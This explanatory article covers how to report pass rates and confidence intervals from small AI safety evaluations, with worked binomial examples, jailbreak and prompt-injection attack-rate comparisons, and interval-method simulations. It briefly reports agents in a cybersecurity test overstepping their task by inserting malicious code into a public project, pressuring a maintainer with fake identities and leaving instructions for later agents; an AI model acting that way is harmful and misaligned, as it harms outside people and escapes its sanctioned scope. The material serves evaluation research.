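# Reporting pass rates from small numbers of AI safety evaluation trials without overstating change

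## Why a pass rate from few trials moves when the model has not changed

An AI safety evaluation checks whether a model does something its developer does not want, such as explaining how to make a poison or obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. The evaluator gives the model a set of prompts or tasks, and a grader (a person, a program or another language model) marks each attempt as a pass if the unwanted behaviour did not occur, or a failure if it did. Each scored attempt is one trial, and the pass rate is the fraction of trials that are passes. Developers and outside testers compare these rates between models and between versions of one model, often based on ten or twenty trials.

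In a refusal test of 20 adversarial prompts (requests worded to talk a model into help it should refuse), the old version of a model might pass 18, or 90%, and the new version 15, or 75%. The new version may be worse. Or both versions may have the same underlying rate, meaning the rate that endless trials under the same conditions would give, and the first result was above it by chance and the second below. To judge between these explanations, the evaluator needs to know not only the two percentages but also how much a result from 20 trials varies when the model has not changed.

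### Why the same model gives different results

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software should in theory always pick the most likely token, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. Above zero, it draws at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal in one trial and a helpful answer in the next.

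Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but not all of it. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He asked a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The replies differ because the server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which occasionally change the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens. A tester who sends prompts to a commercial service cannot control how busy it is. Some reasoning models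 do not accept temperature zero at all, according to *M-GATE* (2026).

When a model answers the same prompt several times, the safety verdict often changes along with the wording. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (a seed is the number that starts off the random draws). A grader model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label across their 20 replies. The share was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. If the labels are reduced to pass and fail, the average share over all 20 replies falls from 25% to 18% or 11%, depending on how partial answers are counted. Some of the changes came from the grader, which occasionally gave identical texts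 different labels. The models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters) and the requests were undisguised, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a frontier model under attack. They do show that a single reply can misrepresent how a model usually treats a prompt.

Instability also varied widely by topic. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that measure, 89% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable, and none of the prompts about self-harm were. The pass rate therefore depends a good deal on which prompts are on the list, and the list is itself a product of chance, since its 20 prompts stand in for a far larger number of requests that people could send. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about benchmarks in general, that the items in any one of them are in effect a sample from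 a much larger set of possible items. A second evaluator, writing 20 prompts to the same brief, would find different weak spots and report a different rate for the same model.

### How far chance moves the result

The simplest model of all this treats each trial as an independent draw with the same probability *p* of a pass. The number of passes in *n* trials then follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* passes is

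C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials are the passes.

Suppose a model's underlying pass rate is 80% and a tester runs 10 trials. The most likely result is 8 passes, which matches the underlying rate, but its probability is only 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 30%. The tester will see 10 passes in 11% of such 10-trial tests, 9 in 27%, 7 in 20%, 6 in 9%, and 5 or fewer in 3%.

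If the tester runs the same 10-trial test again on the same model, the probability of any pair of results is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second. Adding these products for all pairs with the same gap gives the probability of that gap. The two counts match in 22.4% of pairs and differ by one pass in 38.2%. In the remaining 39.4% they differ by two or more passes, so a model that has not changed will seem to have improved or declined by at least 20 percentage points about two times in five. A gap of 30 points or more appears in about 16% of pairs.

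The usual measure of this spread is the standard error, the standard deviation of the pass rate over many repetitions of the test:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 10, the standard error of the pass rate is 0.126, or 12.6 percentage points. In practice *p* is unknown, so evaluators substitute the observed pass rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) sets out this version of the formula and criticises its use for small tests. The difference between two independent tests of equal size has a standard error √2 times as large, because both results vary by chance. With 10 trials each, that is 17.9 points, so a 20-point gap is common even when the model has not changed.

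Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, halving it takes four times as many trials. At an underlying rate of 80%, 100 trials give a standard error of 4 points, and 400 trials give 2 points. The table shows the spread for four sizes of test and the share of repeated tests of an unchanged model that would differ by 10 or by 20 points.

| Trials per test | Standard error (points) | Two tests differ by 10 points or more | Two tests differ by 20 points or more |
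|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | 78% | 39% |
| 20 | 8.9 | 55% | 16% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

*Underlying pass rate 80% in every row; binomial calculation.*

These figures assume that every trial uses a new prompt and a new reply. Rerunning the same 20 prompts will usually change the pass rate less, because many prompts pass every time or fail every time. This stability can mislead testers, because it shows only that the model's behaviour on those 20 prompts is repeatable, not how the model would do on the many requests they are meant to represent.

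### Confidence intervals, false alarms and power

A 95% confidence interval is a range around an observed rate, computed by a method that would capture the underlying rate in about 95% of repetitions of the whole test. People commonly read it as a 95% probability that the underlying rate lies inside the particular range they computed, but as Bowyer and colleagues point out, that is the meaning of a Bayesian credible interval. With few trials, the interval also depends heavily on the formula used to compute it.

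A false alarm is a signal of change when the underlying rate has not changed. Power is the chance that a test signals a change of a stated size when that change is real. For a given number of trials, setting a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms also reduces power. A team might raise an alert whenever the new version of its model passes at least two fewer of 10 trials than the old version did. If both versions have an underlying rate of 80%, the team gets a false alarm in about 20% of comparisons. If the new version's rate has fallen to 60%, the alert goes off about 60% of the time, so the team misses a serious decline in about two cases out of five. Requiring a gap of at least three passes lowers the false alarm rate to about 8%, but it also lowers power to about 40%. With 10 trials per version, no threshold gives both few false alarms and high power, so the team would need to run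 more trials to get both.

### Chance variation and assignable causes

Factories met this problem a century before AI developers did. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's entry *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008) describes how, around 1920, the telephone manufacturer Western Electric found that repeatedly adjusting a production process to correct for departures from its average could make the product more variable. The machine had been working properly, and the adjustments added the extra variation. But a large deviation sometimes did mean that something had broken, and the company assigned Walter Shewhart, a staff physicist, to work out how to tell the two cases apart.

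Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, distinguishes two sources of variation. Chance causes are the many small influences that belong to the process itself and that nobody can usefully trace one by one. An assignable cause is something specific that has changed, and that an engineer can find and remove. In Shewhart's example, if you write the letter *a* repeatedly and try to make every copy the same, the copies still differ because the paper is a little rough and the pencil lead is uneven. But your letters vary within a certain range, and a reader can tell them from someone else's. Shewhart calls a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. A controlled quality still varies, and no amount of care will make it constant.

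In a safety test, random token sampling, server load and which prompts happened to be selected are chance causes. New model weights, an edited system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or a replacement grader are assignable causes. A team that rewrites its system prompt after every dip in a 20-trial score runs into the same problem as Western Electric, because it is mostly responding to noise. If the next score is higher, as it often will be after an unusually low one, the team will credit the rewrite.

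A rate that varies only by chance can still be a bad one. Benneyan (2001), in *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement*, imagines a hospital where half of all medications lead to an adverse event, and that rate is perfectly stable statistically from month to month. There would be no assignable cause to find, because the ordinary process produces these events, and only changing that process would help. The same applies to a model that steadily fails a quarter of its refusal tests.

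### Why the smallest groups fill both ends of a ranking

Chance can also mislead people who rank groups of different sizes. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, gives that title to the formula for the standard error of a mean, σ/√n, which Abraham de Moivre described in 1730. Wainer considers it dangerous not to know this formula. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer and those with the highest are mostly rural, lie in the Midwest, South and West, and often border each other, so clean air and fresh food are a poor explanation for the low rates. Both groups have small populations. A county of 100 people with no cancer deaths is in the lowest group, and a single death would put it among the highest, while the rate in Los Angeles stays close to the national average.

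Wainer found the same pattern in test scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The 50 smallest schools, or 3% of the total, included six of the 50 top-scoring schools, about four times as many as expected if size made no difference, and nine of the 50 lowest-scoring. Size had no apparent overall effect on fifth-grade scores, and at eleventh grade the larger schools did better on average. Looking only at the top-scoring schools would suggest that small schools teach better, and in the 1990s several large foundations, including the Gates Foundation, did fund small schools.

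Evaluators can easily make this mistake when they split safety results by category of harm. If a model's underlying pass rate is 80% in every category, a category with 5 prompts will show a pass rate of 100% about a third of the time, and 60% or lower about a quarter of the time. A category with 100 prompts will almost never do either. If the evaluator then sorts the categories by pass rate, the small ones will tend to appear at the top and bottom of the list, where readers look for the model's strengths and weaknesses.

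### How rarely evaluators report uncertainty

Most published AI evaluations don't help the reader with any of this. For the 2025 review mentioned earlier, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts code 445 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each introducing a new or substantially modified benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% of the articles "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". Later papers sometimes describe this figure more loosely. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), for example, cites it as the share of papers that report any statistics. The figure is also somewhat approximate, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately across the whole questionnaire. The review covers peer-reviewed benchmarks of every kind, about 8% of them on alignment, so it doesn't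 show how often AI companies report intervals for the safety results they publish themselves.

Small tests are unlikely to go away. Bowyer and colleagues observe that evaluators are moving towards specialised tasks with expert-made labels, which are so expensive that a test often has only tens to hundreds of items. One set of 510 labelled contracts cost an estimated $2 million. Chance moves a pass rate most in tests of this size, yet Arawjo found almost no guidance on which statistical methods to use below 100 items. When he checked, two industry evaluation tools, Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo, offered no measure of uncertainty.

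## Deciding what is counted

A pass rate can change not only because of chance or a change in the model, but also because the tester changes what counts as one trial, what counts as a failure, or how many tries an attacker gets. Running more trials does not correct for this. A team has to settle these choices before it does any statistics, and keep them the same in every result it wants to compare.

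### Replies, conversations and whole runs

Suppose a tester sends a model each of 20 prompts five times, and four of the prompts get one unsafe reply each. If each reply is a trial, the model passed 96 of 100, or 96%. If each prompt is a trial, and passes only when all five replies are safe, the model passed 16 of 20, or 80%. Similarly, a model that refuses for nine turns of a conversation and gives in on the tenth has passed 90% of the turns but failed the conversation.

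The choice of what to count matters most for agents (models that work through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser), because one run can contain many unsanctioned actions. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test of seven models on simulated networks, with 122 runs in total. The agents had internet access, and some used it against real people and organisations. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs.

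The trials here are the runs, and 10 of the 122 failed, so the failure rate is 8.2%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 runs gives an average of 0.16 actions per run, which is easy to misread as a 16% failure rate. AISI notes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents", since most came from one agent's sustained activity. Once an agent has taken one such action, it is much more likely to take others, so the later actions add little information about how often agents start. The number of actions is still worth reporting as a sign of how serious the failed runs were.

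Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Counted by run, Mythos 5 failed 9 of 43 (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol failed 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models failed none of their 44 combined. The runs were not completely separate, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. The 10 failures may therefore overstate how many arose independently.

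### What counts as a failure

The security firm Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models by hiding instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email (indirect prompt injection). An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user, so an agent that carried out the action and then told the user counted as having resisted. By that rule, 8,648 of more than 272,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. If the organisers had scored the action alone, the success rate from the same transcripts would have been at least as high, and possibly much higher.

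Refusal tests have their own borderline cases. Larsen's results, for example, shifted noticeably depending on whether a partial answer counted as a pass. A model that refuses every sensitive question, including harmless ones, would pass every trial in a test that scores only refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, recommends adding harmless prompts to catch this. Refusals of harmless requests need a separate count from answers to harmful ones, because a combined pass rate could stay the same even if the model answered more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones.

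### How many attempts the attacker gets

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A tester could therefore report either 5% per attempt or 64% per goal for the same model under the same attack. Comparing one model's rate per attempt with another's rate per goal doesn't show which model is safer.

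Real attempts on a set of goals are rarely this simple. The table compares the formula with prompt-injection results for four Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the Opus 4.5 figures, which come from a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat gives the Opus 4.6 figures, which come from Anthropic's own documentation. The last two rows come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

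| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Observed success | Success predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

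*The tests differ, so only figures from the same test can be compared down a column.*

The observed rate is below the prediction in every row, and the gaps are far wider at 100 and 200 attempts than at 10 or 15, probably because some goals are much harder than others. Suppose half the goals have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 5% per attempt, but after 20 attempts the attacker will have reached only about 44% of the goals, and the figure can never exceed 50%. According to the Stanford chapter's more general result, success on a single prompt approaches certainty exponentially fast, but the average over many prompts rises far more slowly because many of them have a chance close to zero. A tester therefore can't convert a rate per attempt into a rate per goal without knowing how the chance varies between goals. An attacker who learns from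 each failure would complicate the conversion further, since later attempts would be better than earlier ones.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, and gives two conditions for using a difference between two such estimates to claim that one model is safer or one attack stronger. First, it must make sense to compare the underlying quantities, which the paper calls conceptual coherence. Second, each observed rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. The paper gives the analogy of a medical study that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Enrolling more patients would narrow the uncertainty in both figures, but the comparison would still be worthless.

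Their main example comes from a paper by Huang and colleagues on jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method called GCG. GCG searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to the prompt. The researchers ran this search for 500 steps, then generated and scored one reply per prompt. Their own method left the prompt alone and varied the sampling settings. It drew 8 replies at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the grader. A prompt with only a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. Because the 89% is based on the best of 392 replies and the 31% on a single reply, the gap doesn't show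 that the new method is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG credit for the best of 392 strings from its search.

Two rates that share a definition can also mislead if the prompts or the grader do not measure what the tester intends. One widely cited set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy for one, arguably for seven, and not at all for two. A model that answers all ten has a 100% failure rate in that category, even though it may have done very little wrong. Grader errors can also make a comparison misleading when they are more common for one model's replies than for another's.

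These conditions explain how the same model can have very different published rates. Claude Opus 4.5 has a single-attempt rate of 4.7% in the benchmark in the table and 0.5% in Gray Swan's competition. The benchmark used attacks that The Decoder describes as "very strong", while the competition counted attempts from hundreds of participants and also required concealment. A reader who mistook the two figures for successive measurements would wrongly conclude that the model's rate had changed nearly tenfold.

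### Sampling settings and budgets

The effect of sampling settings such as temperature depends on how many attempts are counted. Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the Llama 2 experiment with 100 harmful prompts, drawing 49 replies to each prompt at each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made success less likely on many prompts, but it also gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none, and a small chance is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries. In another experiment, they sent unaltered harmful prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very high temperature, and at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The earlier study that supplied the prompts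 had reported 31% from single replies, with a slightly different grader.

Many testers avoid the question by using greedy decoding (temperature zero). Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) object in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that chatbots normally sample their replies, so a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still give harmful answers in a significant fraction of ordinary conversations. They recommend sampling several replies under realistic settings and judging each one separately.

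Evaluators also need to set fixed budgets for the attacker and the model. Beyer and colleagues point out that the GCG attack at its default settings needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt, while another attack, PAIR, needs at most 60 replies from the target. Papers usually report one result per attack, at whatever budget gave the highest success rate, which can make an attack that uses more computation look better than one that uses less. Beyer and colleagues recommend holding either the budget or the success rate constant. An agent that has to stop after ten minutes has less opportunity to do something harmful than one that works for ten hours, so a lower failure rate may only reflect the shorter run. A token limit can change the verdict even on a single reply, because a model sometimes begins to comply and then refuses, and a grader who sees only the opening may record a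 failure where the full reply would pass.

### Safeguards, system prompts and model versions

Developers often surround a model with filters that block dangerous requests or replies. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and on 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. Either figure can be the right one to report, because the first describes the model itself and the second is closer to what an attacker would meet in the product. AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters in its 122 runs to measure the models' full capability. It had also misconfigured the task prompt in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly treated the task as impossible to solve within the rules. The 8.2% failure rate was measured under those conditions, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

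A system prompt can raise or lower the pass rate. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. Beyer and colleagues saw the opposite when they ran the GCG attack against a small Llama model. The attack succeeded on 77% of prompts with the system prompt and 47% without it.

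In the same experiment, the success rate was 85% with a different chat template (the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message) and 71% when the researchers stored the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Some of these smaller differences may be due to chance, but a careful researcher might have used any of these versions. The name of a model family is therefore not enough to identify what someone tested. In Schneier on Security's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0% within 15 attempts, almost the same as GPT-5.5 at 20.8%, but the other GPT-5.6 variants did worse than Sol. A table with a single row for "GPT-5.6" could show a decline or no change, depending on which variant the tester used.

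Beyer and colleagues trace this kind of noise through every stage of safety testing, from the prompts to the attack to the scoring. Most prompt sets contain only 100 to 500 items, and researchers often use a smaller selection, sometimes as few as 40, without explaining how they chose it. In one test of an attack, mishandling a single invisible whitespace token cut the success rate by 28%. When they compared two popular automated graders on more than five million replies, the success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks and up to 24% for some models. They also point out that small tests are inexpensive and that 50 prompts are enough to show that an attack works if it nearly always does. That is a fair defence of using small tests to demonstrate a large effect, but not of using them to rank two models a few points apart.

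Testers have no settled standard to follow. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### The prompts on the list and the prompts they stand for

The last choice is whether the rate describes only the prompts in the test or the wider population they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The estimate can be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model's replies to the same prompt vary, while generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the test uses only a sample of the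 possible prompts.

Suppose a tester runs 20 prompts ten times each. The model passes all ten trials on 14 prompts, five out of ten on 4 prompts, and none on the other 2. That makes 160 passes in 200 trials, or 80%. For the fixed list, only the 4 mixed prompts contribute any visible variation, because the others gave the same verdict every time:

standard error = √(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) / 20 = 0.016

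For the population, the tester treats the 20 prompt-level pass rates as the data. Their standard deviation is 0.34, which gives

standard error = 0.34 / √20 = 0.076

A rough 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The 200 trials therefore give an interval of about 77% to 83% for these 20 prompts, and about 65% to 95% for the population. Running each prompt 100 times instead of ten, with the same pass rates, would cut the standard error for these 20 prompts from 1.6 points to 0.5, but leave the standard error for the population at 7.6. The tester needs new prompts to narrow the population interval by much. Treating the 200 trials as independent would give a standard error of 2.8 points, which is too large for these 20 prompts and too small for the population.

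NIST found the same pattern in real data when it tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, shows wider intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a model can be clearly better on these questions without good evidence that it would be better on others like them.

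The fixed list is the right target for a team that wants to know whether its patch against 20 known jailbreaks works. A claim that the model refuses 80% of harmful requests needs the wider interval, and it also needs a population that the prompts could plausibly have come from. Twenty prompts that one person wrote in an afternoon represent, at best, the prompts that person would write. Beyer and colleagues similarly argue that real users will not draw their requests from the same simple distribution as public jailbreak sets, so the uncertainty about real-world behaviour is probably larger than any interval computed from the test.

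## Putting an interval around one pass rate

After defining a trial and a failure, a tester can work out which underlying pass rates are compatible with the result. In the refusal test described earlier, the old version of a model passed 18 of 20 adversarial prompts and the new version passed 15. If each prompt is different and goes to the model once, the tester can treat the trials as independent (repeated prompts need a different calculation). There are several ways to compute a 95% interval from such a count, and with only 20 trials they give noticeably different intervals.

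### The textbook interval and its two failures

Most introductory courses teach the Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed pass rate, and the square root is the standard error computed from it. The multiplier is 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

For 15 passes out of 20, the Wald interval is 56% to 94%, which looks reasonable. For 18 out of 20, it is 77% to 103%, which includes impossible pass rates. With 20 trials, the upper limit exceeds 100% at 17, 18 or 19 passes. At 20 passes, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 20 trials had proved that the model never fails. At zero passes, the interval likewise runs from 0% to 0%.

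Both failures occur in real tests. Bowyer and colleagues computed Wald intervals for several models on a 20-question benchmark in which models spell strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the intervals extended past 0 or 100%, and others had zero width. Cutting off the part above 100% leaves the lower limit unchanged, and in a safety test the lower limit is usually what matters. For 18 out of 20, the Wald lower limit of 77% is about seven points higher than the limit from the better methods below.

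### The Wilson interval

The Wald formula goes wrong because it uses the same standard error for every candidate rate. If the underlying rate were 70%, the results of 20-trial tests would vary much more than if it were 97%. In 1927 Edwin Wilson proposed computing a separate standard error for each candidate rate. His interval contains every candidate whose distance from the observed rate is at most 1.96 times that candidate's standard error.

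If the true pass rate were 70%, the standard error over 20 trials would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or 10.2 points, and results up to 20.1 points away would be compatible with it. The observed rate of 90% (18 passes out of 20) is 20 points away, so the interval includes 70%. It excludes 69%, which allows a distance of 20.3 points but is 21 points from the observed rate. At the upper end, the interval includes 97% and excludes 98%, so it runs from about 70% to 97%.

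Nobody has to try the candidates one by one. At each end of the interval, the distance between the observed rate and the candidate is exactly 1.96 of the candidate's standard errors. Squaring both sides of that equation gives a quadratic, and its two solutions are the limits:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 18 out of 20, z²/2n is 0.096, the part after the ± sign is 0.163, and the denominator is 1.192. The limits are (0.996 − 0.163)/1.192 and (0.996 + 0.163)/1.192, or 69.9% and 97.2%. For 15 out of 20, the same steps give 53.1% to 88.8%.

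So the old version's interval is about 70% to 97%, and the new version's is about 53% to 89%. These overlap a good deal, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the pass rates is statistically significant, so a separate test is needed to tell whether the versions differ.

The Wilson interval is centred on the pass rate obtained by adding 1.92 passes and 1.92 failures to the count. For 18 passes out of 20, this moves the centre from the observed 90% to 83.6%. The shift towards 50% keeps the limits between 0 and 100% and gives the interval some width even when every trial is a pass. The simpler Agresti–Coull interval adds two passes and two failures, then applies the Wald formula to the new totals.

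### The Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

Wilson's method still uses the normal distribution to approximate the binomial. In 1934, C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson avoided the approximation by using binomial probabilities directly. Their interval contains every underlying rate that a two-sided binomial test at the 5% level would not reject, given the observed count. For 18 passes out of 20, the interval runs from 68.3% to 98.8%, because a model with the lower rate would pass 18 or more trials 2.5% of the time, and a model with the upper rate would pass 18 or fewer 2.5% of the time.

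A Bayesian tester starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each underlying rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior is uniform (every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible), the updated distribution is

Beta(1 + passes, 1 + failures)

The beta distribution is a family of curves between 0 and 1, and its two parameters here work like counts of passes and failures. For 18 passes out of 20, the distribution is Beta(19, 3). Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% credible interval of 69.6% to 97.0%. Given the uniform prior, the underlying rate has a 95% probability of being in this range and an 82% probability of being above 80%.

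| Method | 18 passes out of 20 | 20 passes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

*95% intervals.*

The last three methods nearly agree, and all three put the lower limit for 18 out of 20 well below the Wald figure. The Bayesian interval for 20 out of 20 excludes 100% only because the method cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end. A one-sided limit is better for a test with no failures.

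SciPy, a free Python library, computes the Wilson interval with `binomtest(18, 20).proportion_ci(method="wilson")`. Replacing "wilson" with "exact" gives the Clopper-Pearson interval, and `beta(19, 3).interval(0.95)` gives the Bayesian interval.

### Why more trials can make the Wald interval worse

A tester can judge these methods by their coverage, meaning how often their intervals contain the underlying rate. If a model's underlying pass rate is 90%, the Wald interval's coverage is about 88% with 20 trials, 81% with 30 and 88% with 50. The Wilson interval's coverage is 96% or 97% at all three sizes. Each figure is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all the results whose interval contains 90%.

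The drop in coverage at 30 trials comes from a single result, 29 passes, which has a 14% chance of occurring. Its Wald interval starts at 90.2%, just above the underlying rate of 90%. With 20 trials, the interval for 19 passes starts at 85.4%, so it still contains 90%. Coverage jumps as the number of trials changes because the intervals for results like these switch between containing the underlying rate and missing it.

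Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call this behaviour "chaotic" and show that it is far more persistent than statisticians had appreciated. They also conclude that the usual textbook rules for when the Wald interval is safe are unreliable. One such rule requires at least five expected passes and five expected failures. The 50-trial test above meets this rule, with 45 and 5 respectively, but its Wald interval still misses the underlying rate 12% of the time. Goldstein-Greenwood (2025), in *Poor performance of Wald CIs for proportions*, explains that Brown and colleagues found it more accurate to speak of "lucky" and "unlucky" combinations of rate and sample size than to say that the interval gets steadily less reliable as the rate nears 0% or 100%. A tester can't know which kind of combination a test has, because the underlying rate is unknown.

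For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose prior adds half a pass and half a failure instead of one of each. For larger samples they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval. An interval can have better coverage than the Wald interval without being wider. A follow-up paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002), compared the expected lengths of the Wald interval and four alternatives. Agresti–Coull was always the longest, but the other three were shorter than the Wald interval except at pass rates near 0% or 100%.

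### Simulations of AI evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated language model evaluations, where they knew the underlying rate. They drew 100 underlying rates from a uniform distribution between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), making 80,000 simulated tests. They counted how often each method's interval contained the underlying rate, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

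The Wald intervals contained the underlying rate less often than they should at every sample size. Even with 100 trials, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage at all sizes, and the Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative to formulas, did about as badly as Wald. To bootstrap a 20-trial test, the tester draws 20 results at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and computes the pass rate. After doing this thousands of times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. Resampling can only repeat results from the original test, so if the model passed all 20 trials, every resample is also 20 out of 20 and the interval again has zero width.

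This experiment gave the Bayesian method an advantage because the underlying rates came from the same uniform distribution that served as its prior. Under that condition, a 95% credible interval is mathematically guaranteed to have exactly 95% coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also ran simulations in which the underlying rates clustered around 50%, 83% or 17% while the prior stayed uniform. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide with few trials, but the problem faded fairly quickly as trials were added. The Wilson interval has no prior, so its good performance doesn't depend on such a match.

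Arawjo ran a harder set of simulations to choose the default methods for his evalstats software. For pass/fail data he used 12 fixed underlying rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. The focus on extreme rates suits safety tests, where developers hope for pass rates close to 100%.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
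| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Bayesian (beta) | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

*Nominal 95% intervals in Arawjo's simulations of pass/fail tests. The lowest coverage is for the worst combination of underlying rate and number of trials.*

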